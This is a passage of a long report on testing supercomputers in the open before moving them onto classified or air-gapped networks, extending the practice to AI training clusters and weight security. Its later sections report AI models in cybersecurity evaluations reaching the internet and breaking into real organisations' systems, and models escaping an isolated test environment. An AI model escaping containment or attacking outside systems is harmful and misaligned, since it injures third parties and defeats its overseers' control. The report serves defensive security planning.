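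That is also why the classifiers must reject binary files, which a person can't read directly. Even a file that looks harmless can contain hidden data. *Trusted Download*, older Defense Security Service guidance for military contractors, lists file formats and "slack space" among the problems. Slack space is the unused end of a disk block, where pieces of an earlier file may survive.

The quickest solution is often not to send the log. If the programmer can reproduce the crash on Tuolumne with an invented input, she can show everything to HPE. If the crash depends on the classified input, she or a cleared colleague has to investigate it on El Capitan. The repair may be only a few lines of text, which someone could copy to the open system after a review. If nobody does, the open version will still contain the fault, and the next version she sends to El Capitan could reintroduce it.

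### Trinity's crash at 8,000 nodes

After Trinity's halves were joined, crashes occurred at about 8,000 nodes. This is the best-documented case of a fault that appeared after a move. Hemmert and colleagues report that a crash could slow other people's programs or stop the whole machine. Staff kept Trinity open to users but limited jobs to about 2,000 nodes.

The miscounting of memory in hugepages caused crashes in combination with a second setting. Linux can let programs reserve more memory than a node has, on the assumption that they won't use all of it. Trinity's staff had turned this feature off, so the system should have refused excessive requests. Because of the miscounting, a program could still take too much memory and crash the node. Staff turned the feature back on until Cray delivered a fix.

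The search for the cause took months. Hemmert and colleagues say that error messages missing from Slurm complicated it, and they don't attribute the delay to classification. The missing messages would have made the fault harder to identify on an open network too.

Classification may still have slowed the work, since the same paper says that sending logs to Cray and SchedMD had been easy while half of Trinity was in the open. But cleared staff had direct access to the crashed nodes and could read any log, so the case is only weak evidence that faults take longer to solve behind an air gap.

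The suppliers also kept helping after the move. Slurm sometimes started a large program before all its nodes were ready, and the launch failed. Staff found partial fixes and were still discussing a permanent one with both companies in 2018. Cray's specialists helped make the Los Alamos code xRAGE three times as fast. They shared the idea behind the speedup with Cray's developers, who built an improvement into the company's standard communication library that December. A method can be unclassified even if the calculation that prompted it is secret, so a supplier with a few cleared staff can learn a lot from a machine that its other engineers can't see.

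### How the two sides drift apart

Every later update to El Capitan's software also has to be installed on Tuolumne, or the open machine gradually becomes a worse guide to the classified one. The classified side can be ahead of the open side as well as behind it, because new hardware can require newer software. In March 2026 Gonsiorowski announced Lynx, a classified cluster similar to an existing one called Dane but with twice the memory per node and a network twice as fast. Lynx needs a newer version of the laboratory's operating system, and staff were still working out how that would affect users.

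It helps to know exactly which programming tools each machine has. Ferrell, Goetsch and Lapid (2024), in *Spack-Based Production Programming Environments on Cray Shasta*, describe how Los Alamos used to install these tools separately for each cluster, without an inventory. Their team now issues them in dated sets, such as 2023-09 and 2024-06. If the open and classified machines have the same sets, a programmer can use the same one on the classified machine that she used for her tests on the open one.

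Data on the two systems also gets out of sync. If a physicist corrects an unclassified table of material properties on Tuolumne, the SCF will have the old table until somebody transfers the new one. A correction made on the SCF might never reach Tuolumne, because the new values could be classified.

The classified and unclassified sides can also offer different services. When Red Storm was new, its status web pages and the tool for searching its manuals and reporting problems were only on Sandia's restricted unclassified network, according to *Red Storm Usage Model* (Jefferson and Sturtevant, 2005). Users on the classified side could check the job queue from the command line, but for much of the other help they had to use a computer on the unclassified network.

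Livermore now tries to offer the same services in every zone, including language models that run on its own hardware. It opened its language-model service, LLamaMe, in the Collaboration and Restricted Zones in September 2024 and in the SCF seven months later (LLNL, 2025). By October 2025 the three zones had the following models (LLNL, 2025). A token is a word or part of a word, and the token limit is how much text a model can handle at once.

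| Zone | Model | Limit in tokens | NVIDIA processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration Zone | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 64,000 | 2 A100 |
| Restricted Zone | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4,000 | 1 A100 |
| SCF | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 110,000 | 4 H100 |

The classified service had the newest processors and the highest limit, and the weakest service was on an unclassified network. LLNL had upgraded the Collaboration Zone and the SCF to the larger model together, so the air gap doesn't necessarily leave the SCF with a worse service.

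The order changed again over the following months. LLNL first added more models in the two open zones. Its documentation for the service shows this intermediate stage, with two models in the Collaboration Zone, five in the Restricted Zone and still only one in the SCF. LLNL then raised the SCF's total to six, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The bulletin numbers date both changes to between October 2025 and March 2026, so this lag was at most about five months.

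These models are fairly easy to mirror because their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are enough to run it. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits easily on the one-way link's server. Livermore gives each user $500 a year to spend on commercial models that run on the developer's computers, but *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) marks these for controlled unclassified information only. A laboratory can put a commercial model behind an air gap only if the developer agrees to provide a copy, as OpenAI did for Venado at Los Alamos.

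### How staff notice

A user may discover drift when a code that works on one side fails on the other. Robinson and colleagues warn that even two programmers on the same project can get "strange errors" if their account settings differ. Running the same automatic tests everywhere can reveal such differences before they interrupt work.

The weapons laboratories have extended these tests to each other's machines. According to LLNL, from 2 May 2023 programmers at Livermore could start tests on Trinitite, the small test system at Los Alamos, without logging in to it. *Remote Computing Enablement* (Consolati, 2023) listed four available machines that June, two at each laboratory, all on restricted unclassified networks. By 2025 LLNL had added classified machines. Programmers at Los Alamos and Sandia could run tests on El Capitan and Sierra, and those at Livermore and Sandia could use Crossroads.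 LLNL listed no classified machine at Sandia.

These tests cross between laboratories, but LLNL lists its unclassified and classified networks separately, and nothing on the list connects the two levels. To detect drift between Tuolumne and El Capitan, staff therefore have to run the same unclassified test on both and compare the results. The comparison is best done on the SCF, because Tuolumne's results can be moved up to the classified side in minutes, while El Capitan's would need a review before they could be moved down. Livermore already has a suitable tool on both sides in CDash, a website that displays test results. According to its list of technical bulletins, LLNL introduced CDash in the two open zones and later made it generally available in all three.

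This method works only for tests with unclassified inputs. The laboratory cannot reproduce a fault on an unclassified system if it appears only with a real weapon design, so it needs a separate set of classified tests to find such faults.

### The cost in people

The need for clearances is the clearest drawback. The National Academies' *Workforce Needs* (2023), a chapter of an official review of NNSA's computing, found that new staff take a long time to become fully useful, partly because of the clearance process and partly because the work combines several fields. The review also found that the laboratories struggle to recruit and keep people. Few US citizens go on to graduate study in science and engineering, and restrictions on foreign nationals are increasing. The review quotes an Energy Department report that says a strong computer science graduate could earn more than $300,000 a year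 at a large internet company, many times a laboratory salary.

Those findings apply to weapons computing as a whole, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from isolated networks. A laboratory with no air gap would still have to compete with that salary. A new programmer can do useful work on an open twin while waiting for a clearance. The National Academies also recommend more university partnerships and fellowships to bring in future staff, and students on those programmes need machines they can use.

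Running two sides also means doing many jobs twice. The file interchange service has a server in each of four environments, and each zone has its own hardware for language models. Someone with the right clearance has to maintain the classified equipment. If users sent down 20 logs a week for review and each of the two classifiers spent an hour on every log, the reading alone would be a full-time job.

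None of these accounts includes the number of extra administrators the laboratories employ, but it may not be large. Westlund's slides list 13 people, including contractors and colleagues from other groups, who worked on a range of services that includes the language models in all three zones. One team can design a service once and install it several times. The second installation takes less work than the first, though it still needs attention whenever something changes.

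Some staff who do this work think the arrangement helps them. The team behind Dark Storm, Sandia's high-security version of Red Storm, tried to test new codes on Red Storm first and moved its standard tools across almost unchanged. Noe and colleagues wrote in 2010 that progressing from lower security levels to higher ones had "proven beneficial" for administering the system and for developing and testing programs. However, the high-security side had no long-term tape backup and at first no way to compile code. Noe and colleagues were also judging a prototype with few users, so their view is weak evidence about the workload at a centre that serves three laboratories.

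The air gap may not be the main reason suppliers are slow to help. Ferrell and colleagues complain that problems with Cray's software take time to solve because Los Alamos doesn't have the source code for a key communication library, Cray is slow to answer requests, and corrections then wait for its next release. They don't mention classification. If a correction has to wait months for a release, a few days spent reviewing a log add little to the delay. The air gap adds much more delay when engineers need to see a new log after every attempted repair, and for those faults a cleared engineer on site helps more than a faster review.

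## Venado, an AI machine that moved and received a commercial model

Livermore's language-model service runs models whose weights anyone can download. In 2025, Los Alamos moved a supercomputer called Venado to a classified network and used it to run o3, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret. o3 is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

### A year of open science

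HPE delivered Venado in March 2024, and officials opened it on 15 April. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024) lists 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins a conventional processor to a GPU, and 920 chips without GPUs. Joshua Keating visited in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* and puts Venado's speed at about 10 exaflops, over three times El Capitan's peak. That figure must refer to the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. Venado was only 19th in August 2025 in the standard ranking, which uses higher-precision arithmetic.

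Danny Perez's team used Venado to train models that predict the forces between atoms. These models learn from quantum mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow. The team's software reduced the number of calculations needed by choosing the atomic arrangements that would add most to the training data. With Venado, the team could run tens of thousands of calculations a day and have a new model within 24 hours. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) estimates that the calculations for each model would otherwise have taken weeks. The article gives no error rates, so it is better evidence of Venado's speed than of the models' accuracy.

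Another team trained a model with 3 billion parameters (weights) to predict how steel, aluminium, tungsten, shale and PBX, a type of explosive, break. Most earlier scientific models had fewer than a million parameters and needed retraining for each material, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory in a later part of the same series. The team used Venado to produce the training data and train the model, but most of the project's physics simulations ran on Chicoma, an older machine for open science. The team also found that a few million parameters were enough in some cases, so part of the work didn't need Venado.

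Venado's year in the open was long for this kind of machine. Vox reports that supercomputers at Los Alamos now last three to five years, so Venado may have spent a fifth to a third of its working life in the open, compared with about 4% for El Capitan.

### The agreement and the move

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). The company said it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Venado for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado would move to a classified network.

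That May, Mark Chadwick, an associate director at Los Alamos, said the laboratory had always planned the move. The announcement of Venado's opening hadn't mentioned the plan, although Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) described the machine as supporting both public and classified research. Chadwick also said the move "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". The laboratory therefore seems to have ended the open period because it wanted the machine for classified AI work, not because testing had reached a particular point.

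The published dates of the move conflict. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote on 1 May 2025 that Venado was moving, and on 28 August it announced that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox reports that the weights arrived in May and that Venado moved in August. On Vox's timeline, OpenAI's weights could have spent about three months on a machine still on an unclassified network. Los Alamos is probably the better source for its own machine, and Vox may have mistaken the announcement date for the date of the move. The move may also have begun in May and taken until August.

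### How the weights arrived

OpenAI sent the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Vox. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but even a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Carrying the drives by hand meant the files didn't have to pass over the internet or through an unclassified server at the laboratory, where somebody might have copied them.

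OpenAI and the laboratory both had secrets to protect. Anyone who stole o3's weights could run the model without OpenAI's permission and retrain it to ignore its safety rules. The laboratory's secrets were in the questions and documents its staff would give the model. Customers normally send their questions to computers that OpenAI or its partners control, but weapons scientists couldn't do that with classified questions.

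The air gap protects both parties' secrets from outsiders, but they still have to trust each other. OpenAI can't monitor how the model is used or shut it off remotely, and it relies on the laboratory's administrators not to copy the files. In its announcement, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. These researchers could inspect classified work in person, but OpenAI hasn't said how often they do or whether they can stop a use they object to.

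The laboratory had to load large files that nobody can check by reading. Some formats for storing weights can run code when a program opens them, so it would make sense to require a format that holds only numbers. That still wouldn't rule out a model trained to give subtly wrong answers about certain subjects. The air gap doesn't protect against this, and staff would have to catch it by checking the model's answers against other evidence.

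OpenAI probably can't get its copy of the weights back, because drives that have also held weapons data can't simply leave the building. The laboratory could delete the files or destroy the drives, which would protect both OpenAI's secrets and its own, but OpenAI would need a cleared employee there to confirm that this was done.

### Who uses the model, and how it might change

Scientists at the three laboratories query the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Officials didn't let Keating try the model.

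Users can question a model through a chat window without access to its weights, which they would need to copy it. The software that runs the model has to read the weights, and whoever administers that software can read them too unless there are special protections. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has published who can open the weight files or whether they are encrypted.

They haven't explained how they update the model either. Los Alamos named o3 in August 2025, while the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) referred only to OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models". Vox named only o3 in April 2026. OpenAI has released stronger models since o3, so if nobody has brought in a new copy, the classified users are well behind its ordinary customers.

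Replacing the model should be fairly easy, because a new set of weights can arrive the same way as the first. Fixing a fault would be harder because, as with a crash on a classified machine, the laboratory would have to reproduce it with an unclassified question or ask one of OpenAI's cleared researchers to investigate on site.

Los Alamos has since put another AI tool on its classified network, a chatbot called Terrier that searches more than two million documents on nuclear weapons, some of them from the 1940s (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Language models summarise the documents and pick out keywords, which experts can review. To answer a question, Terrier finds relevant documents and draws on them, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages the project, said that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index everything. The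 laboratory doesn't say in its article whether Terrier runs on Venado or uses OpenAI's model.

Terrier's developers also had to control access within the classified network, which an air gap doesn't do. Everyone on the network has a clearance, but each person may see only the documents that their work requires. A chatbot that could read all two million documents might reveal the contents of one to somebody not allowed to see it. With retrieval, the search software can leave out documents the user may not see before it passes any to the language model.

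### Running a finished model and training one

Training a model means repeatedly having it make predictions from data, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights slightly. Running a finished model does not change its weights. A service like the one for o3 handles many separate requests, each on a small group of processors, so a failed node interrupts only a few people. By contrast, training a very large model is a single job in which thousands of processors exchange results at every step, so one failure can stop them all.

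Training also needs more memory than running a model. A common training method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, not counting the data passing through the model, while running the model takes two. For the 3-billion-parameter fracture model, that means about 48 gigabytes for training and 6 for running.

The only specific details Los Alamos has published about AI on the classified Venado are about running a model. Its August 2025 announcement says the machine runs o3 and lists subjects for future work, such as the ageing of plutonium. The training projects it describes in detail, on materials and fracture, date from the open year. Keating writes that information from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is "now training data for artificial intelligence", but he doesn't name a model trained on it or the computer that did the training. The laboratory may well train small models on the classified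 side, since Venado is good at it and there would be little reason to announce them. But it has published no example of training a large language model on Venado, on either network. Venado is therefore good evidence that a company can deliver a finished model to an isolated machine, but very weak evidence about training one there.

Staff can give o3 secrets without changing its weights, so the weights don't absorb any weapons data. Saved conversations contain secrets, but the laboratory can store those separately. If the laboratory trained o3 further on classified documents, the model might reproduce parts of them, and the laboratory would have to treat the whole model as classified. OpenAI couldn't then offer the improved version to its other customers. The laboratory would also have no simple way to hide some of what the model had learned from a user who wasn't entitled to it, whereas Terrier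 can leave out the relevant documents.

### What open users lost

Vox reports that the move cut off a number of research projects, but doesn't name them. Perez's team had been working with a German research centre towards a single model that could describe any material. Foreign partners can't normally get a Q clearance, so they couldn't have used Venado once it was on the classified network. Chicoma was still available for open science, but such work would probably be much slower without Venado, since the laboratory estimated that each new model would take weeks instead of a day.

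Los Alamos National Laboratory did not announce an open twin for Venado. In August 2025 it said it planned another AI machine for basic science in 2026. That October it announced two machines, Mission and Vision, and said it expected both to be operating in 2027 if Congress funded them. Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space" and replace Crossroads. Vision will replace Venado for unclassified work.

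Mission and Vision will use the same NVIDIA processor family and type of network, and Los Alamos expects their AI capabilities to be similar. That would make Vision a good place to prepare code for Mission, much as programmers use Tuolumne for El Capitan. NVIDIA describes Vision as a place to test methods and train models before "higher-consequence work". Los Alamos hasn't published Vision's size, so it isn't clear how closely Mission and Vision will resemble Livermore's pair.

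The schedule has slipped, or at least become vaguer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), published in July, puts full deployment of the two machines "in 2027 and 2028", and the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gives the same years. Vox had reported in April that both would debut that summer, but the only hardware due then was a first server for testing. Venado's former open users will therefore have waited about two years, possibly three, for a replacement.

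The July announcement also covers two other names. Starlight is the first of three parts of Mission, and Veritas is a separate machine.

| Machine | Network | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight | Presumably classified, as part of Mission | Later in 2026 |
| Mission | Classified | Full deployment in 2027 and 2028, with Vision |
| Vision | Unclassified | Full deployment in 2027 and 2028, with Mission |
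| Veritas | Not announced; probably unclassified | Alongside Mission and Vision |

Starlight will fill only two racks, each apparently holding 72 of NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs. Los Alamos expects each Rubin to have more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's GPUs, which would give the two racks about two-thirds of Venado's total AI performance.

Veritas will serve Laboratory Directed Research and Development, which funds the laboratory's own research projects. Vision will support the same programme on an unclassified network, which is the main reason to think Veritas will be unclassified too. NVIDIA says Veritas will have about 1,150 processors without GPUs, half as many as Mission, and will test technology for the laboratory's larger systems.

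Los Alamos hasn't announced whether Mission will have an open period. Outside scientists would have less need for one with Vision available, but the laboratory would still have to find the faults that appear only on the full machine.

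## Testing an AI training cluster in the open and then isolating it

Venado received a model that OpenAI had already trained. A company that wants to train its own models on an isolated cluster has to get the whole machine working first, then keep changing its software for as long as training continues.

The risk of theft is one reason to accept that trouble. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) pointed out that a model's weights contain the results of all the computing, data and research that went into it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model like it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief with a copy could avoid nearly all of the expense.

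The other reason is that models may attack outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An air gap helps with both problems by removing the network route out, but a model could still damage the cluster it runs on.

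### Security levels and current practice

RAND defined five security levels by the attacks a system could probably stop. At level 3, these include attacks by criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 adds most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 (SL5) adds most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL5, model weights that aren't being used to serve customers stay on a completely isolated network, and staff may not plug in an outside device even to debug a critical fault.

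In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best attackers. The levels are therefore based on informed opinion about what would work, and nobody has tested them as a set.

Serious work on SL5 began the next year. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, started in March 2025. Its co-lead, Thiergart (2025), said in *Security* that the group wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years.

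The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and proposes an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models inside the company. Within it, the most valuable weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about six months to copy out. According to the draft, this limit works only if the enclave's legitimate output is much smaller than the weights.

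RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 data centers for running finished models and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. The design assumes fixed software and very limited connections. Those assumptions suit running a finished model much better than training one, because programmers change the code constantly during training. RAND's newer, more hopeful conclusion therefore doesn't apply to a training cluster.

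Official standards are still at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with supercomputers and finds no established security standards specifically for AI data centres. For a workshop in July, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for level 3.

AI companies have tightened their networks without going as far as an air gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and that fewer accounts have standing access to systems holding weights. Administrators can change that default, and Anthropic doesn't describe any of the clusters as air-gapped. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, the recommendations for the industry in Anthropic's policy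 on catastrophic risks include RAND's level 4. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, although being listed as contributors doesn't imply that they endorse all of it.

### Six steps and their pass conditions

The company can adapt the weapons laboratories' sequence for such a cluster. During the open period it would train only disposable models built from public data and published designs, so that a thief would gain nothing by copying them. It would also keep its own training methods off the machine. No published standard sets out this procedure, and the numbers below are suggestions.

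| Step | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Test the hardware with public data and disposable models | A job on the whole cluster recovers after staff switch off nodes without warning, and repeated short runs give identical weights |
| Fix faults with the vendors | Three weeks at full load without an unexplained stop |
| Wipe and verify | Storage is blank or new, and the firmware on every device matches a trusted copy |
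| Disconnect | Staff have traced every cable and radio that leaves the cluster, and removed all but the approved links |
| Prove the disconnection | Testers who try to send data out from every type of device fail, and the same test detects a link that staff reconnect on purpose |
| Load valuable weights | A worthless file of the same size has already been through loading, training, backup and deletion |

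The conditions need to be measurable. The criteria LeGendre and Bertsch list for El Capitan required installation and formal acceptance to be "substantially" complete, and people under pressure to start work could argue about what that means.

Some chips calculate incorrectly without reporting an error. Guo and Tomlinson call this silent data corruption and say many defective chips pass factory tests. Staff can look for these chips by training a small model twice from the same starting point, with settings that fix the order of the arithmetic, and comparing the weights bit by bit. The second run should use different nodes, because a bad chip might make the same mistake twice.

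The second condition counts only stops that nobody can explain, because requiring no failures at all would be unrealistic. Hardware on the largest AI clusters fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson. If unexplained stops happened at random about once a week, the chance of three weeks without one would be 5%, so three clean weeks are fairly good evidence that they happen less often than that. The test has to start again after any major repair.

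Wiping the cluster is meant to remove anything an intruder left behind during the open period, including altered firmware. Guo and Tomlinson single out baseboard management controllers, small processors that let administrators restart a node and update its firmware remotely. Staff should unplug the cluster from outside networks before wiping it, or an intruder could get back in before it is permanently disconnected.

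They should also check the routines that clear memory between jobs, because without them a GPU may keep one job's data where the next job can read it. They could write a recognisable pattern into every node's memory, run the routines, and then search for the pattern. This check would have revealed that Trinity's wiping scripts were missing.

To isolate the cluster, the company has to disconnect more than the main internet cable. The management network, the building's cooling controls and a vendor's remote support line can all provide a way out. If the company keeps a one-way link for bringing in data, as Livermore does, someone has to show that nothing can travel back along it.

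### An internet connection that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show why the fifth step can't be skipped. In each test, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it had no internet access. But an outside firm, Irregular, had built some of the test environments, and these were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

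Neither company knew until late July 2026, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models didn't need to get past any barrier to get online. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The mistake had therefore affected tests about six months before anyone discovered it.

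Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped. A month later, it acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had also found configuration mistakes in its own internal test environments, though none had led to a compromise outside those environments. It now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

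These were test environments, most of them far smaller than a training cluster, so the case can't show how often a cluster would have the same fault. But a cluster has many more devices and cables, and more people who can change them. Relying on a network diagram that shows no outside connection would be a mistake, just as relying on the prompt was. Searching the records afterwards is also a poor substitute for a test, since Anthropic missed a case in its first search.

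Staff test the isolation by trying to contact an outside server from the login nodes, compute nodes, storage servers and management controllers. They do this before any valuable weights arrive and again after every change to the cabling or network settings. They also reconnect a link on purpose to check that the test detects it, because a broken test would also show that nothing got out. The SL5 draft builds on NIST's catalogue of protections, which calls for regular attempts to get data out, known as exfiltration tests.

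A capable model can help look for gaps in the cluster's isolation. Anthropic recommends that testers have the model study the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. A cluster's owner could use a model whose weights are already public, so that a successful escape would not leak secret weights.

### What eleven months would cost

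El Capitan spent about five months in the open after acceptance, and England and colleagues planned for production to start about six months after the move. Together, these periods total about eleven months, or 13% of a seven-year life, which is roughly how long Sierra lasted. An AI cluster may be competitive for a much shorter time. If its useful life is three years, eleven months is 31% of it.

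| Months from acceptance to normal isolated work | Two-year life | Three-year life | Seven-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (as planned for El Capitan) | 46% | 31% | 13% |
| 6 | 25% | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 13% | 8% | 4% |

A cluster that cost $3 billion and lasted three years would be worth about $83 million a month if its value were spread evenly. Eleven months would be worth more than $900 million, and three months $250 million.

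Much of El Capitan's delay came from circumstances that an AI company wouldn't share. Three laboratories had to bring over many different codes, and production had to wait for a six-month campaign to start. A company with one main training program might need only a month after disconnection, or three months in total if it could finish the open tests in two.

The table also overstates the loss because it attributes all of the time to isolation, when any new cluster needs testing and repair. If a cluster on an ordinary network took two months to begin normal work, an eleven-month process would add only nine months, or 25% of a three-year life. Some of the public research done in the open months might also be useful.

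On the other hand, the early months are probably worth more than the later ones, since competitors will soon have better chips. If the value of a month's computing halved every year, the first eleven months would account for 54% of the total value over three years, and the first three months for 18%. If the value fell that fast, a company could still test its cluster in the open and then isolate it, as the laboratories did, but it would have to isolate it sooner.

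### Clusters that grow, break and spread

The calculation assumes that the whole cluster arrives at once, as El Capitan more or less did. AI companies often add to a cluster in stages and want to use each part immediately. They could isolate one section at a time. Suppose four equal sections arrive three months apart and each needs three months of testing. The first could start isolated work in month 3 instead of waiting until the last is ready in month 12. By month 12, the first three sections would have done nine, six and three months of isolated work.

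Each section still loses three months, so this doesn't reduce the total computing time spent on testing. It also means the full cluster first runs as one machine behind the air gap, as Trinity did, and faults that appear only at full size will be harder to fix there. A company that expects to run jobs across all four sections could keep its valuable weights off the cluster until it has tested the sections together, but it would then lose most of the early start.

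Replacement parts are a continuing problem because each one comes from outside and may contain altered firmware. If a cluster had 100,000 GPUs and 5% failed each year, staff would replace about 14 a day. Thiergart and colleagues want critical hardware inspected before first use, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They also want staff with the highest level of vetting to escort visiting vendors at all times.

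Handling spares in batches would be more practical. Staff could test each batch on a small open system and load trusted firmware onto it before taking it into the isolated area. If this took two weeks, about 190 GPUs would be in the queue at any time, a small number for a cluster of that size. Parts that can store data would have to stay inside or be destroyed, as at the weapons laboratories. Staff would also need to repeat the disconnection test regularly, because someone could plug in the wrong cable during any repair.

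Training is harder to isolate when it is spread across several sites. Companies spread it out because one site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which links data centres in different places with its own optical fibre, and warn that attackers could target such links.

The SL5 draft keeps each weight enclave in a single building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Transfers that exceed the outbound limit must go on encrypted drives. In ordinary training, processors exchange results at every step, often within seconds, so carrying drives between sites would be far too slow. The draft speculatively suggests a form of training in which sites exchange updates only once a day.

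The weapons laboratories accept encrypted links between their sites, but even their 100-gigabit link would take 160 seconds to carry one two-terabyte update. Training across sites would need much faster links or much less frequent updates. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encryption could protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. Until someone settles that, keeping each isolated training run at one site is safer, although it limits the run's size.

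### Commercial pressure

NNSA can make its weapons programme wait for a machine, but an AI company that waits may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise a pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of these commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because falling behind would be bad for safety. A company could use the same argument to put off isolating its cluster indefinitely.

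Companies accept some delay when they see a specific danger. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that after the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks and OpenAI paused some for two weeks. Other training continued during both pauses. In April, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. So there is some precedent for a delay of weeks, but not for keeping a whole new cluster out of normal use for eleven months.

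A company could keep training on its old cluster while it tested the new one, as the weapons programme did with Sierra. Common rules would also help, because competitors would face the same delay. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a phased standard that governments could require when they buy AI services or approve exports. Companies could also use it to show investors and insurers that they are secure.

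Isolation is less useful if the company soon copies the finished weights to internet-connected servers for its customers, because a thief can try to steal them there instead. It makes more sense for models that the company keeps for its own use. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose models might be worth more inside the company than as a product.

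A company could build a suitable cluster, run it on an ordinary network and isolate it later. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to do this within six months of deciding to. They would have to plan the building and choose the chips years ahead, because neither is easy to change afterwards. Isolating the cluster later would also protect only the model weights produced after that point, since the company couldn't rule out that someone had already copied the earlier ones.

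## Developing AI on an open cluster beside an isolated one

An AI company could copy the laboratories' pairs by keeping a smaller cluster on an ordinary network, with the same chips and software as its isolated one. Programmers would write and test code on the smaller cluster, where they can use the internet and work with the vendors' engineers. They would then move the code to the isolated cluster for the largest training runs. Los Alamos plans to share AI software between a classified and an unclassified machine in a similar way. NVIDIA says URSA, the laboratory's system of AI agents for planning experiments and running simulations, already runs on Venado and will run on Mission and Vision.

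### Dividing the work

The table shows one way to divide the main stages of AI development between the two clusters. Kernels are the short programs that do most of the arithmetic on a GPU, and data pipelines collect and clean the training data. Further training after the main run teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

| Work | Cluster | Into the isolated cluster | Out of it |
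|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Open | Source code | Crash reports |
| Data pipelines | Open for collection, isolated for the final selection | Many terabytes of text and images | Nothing |
| Small-scale experiments | Open | The best designs and settings | Nothing |
| Full training | Isolated | Code and data from the work above | Error logs |
| Evaluation | Isolated, with tests written in the open | Test questions | Scores |
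| Further training | Isolated | Practice tasks and users' feedback | Scores |
| Serving to users | Either | Users' requests | Answers, or the weights themselves |

Kernels suit the open cluster best, because most of their faults appear on a single chip and the chip's manufacturer can help fix them. A company can also test a kernel on a model with made-up dimensions, so the test doesn't reveal the design of its next model. Livermore does something similar when it gives manufacturers Quicksilver in place of a real weapons code.

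Full training and all later work require the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would keep that work inside the weight enclaves, where programmers may not write code interactively. Without another cluster, staff would have to test and sign every fix before a programmer could try it. Even with another cluster, staff could realistically review only the changes to the code, since the largest codebases at leading AI companies contain billions of lines, according to the think tank IFP.

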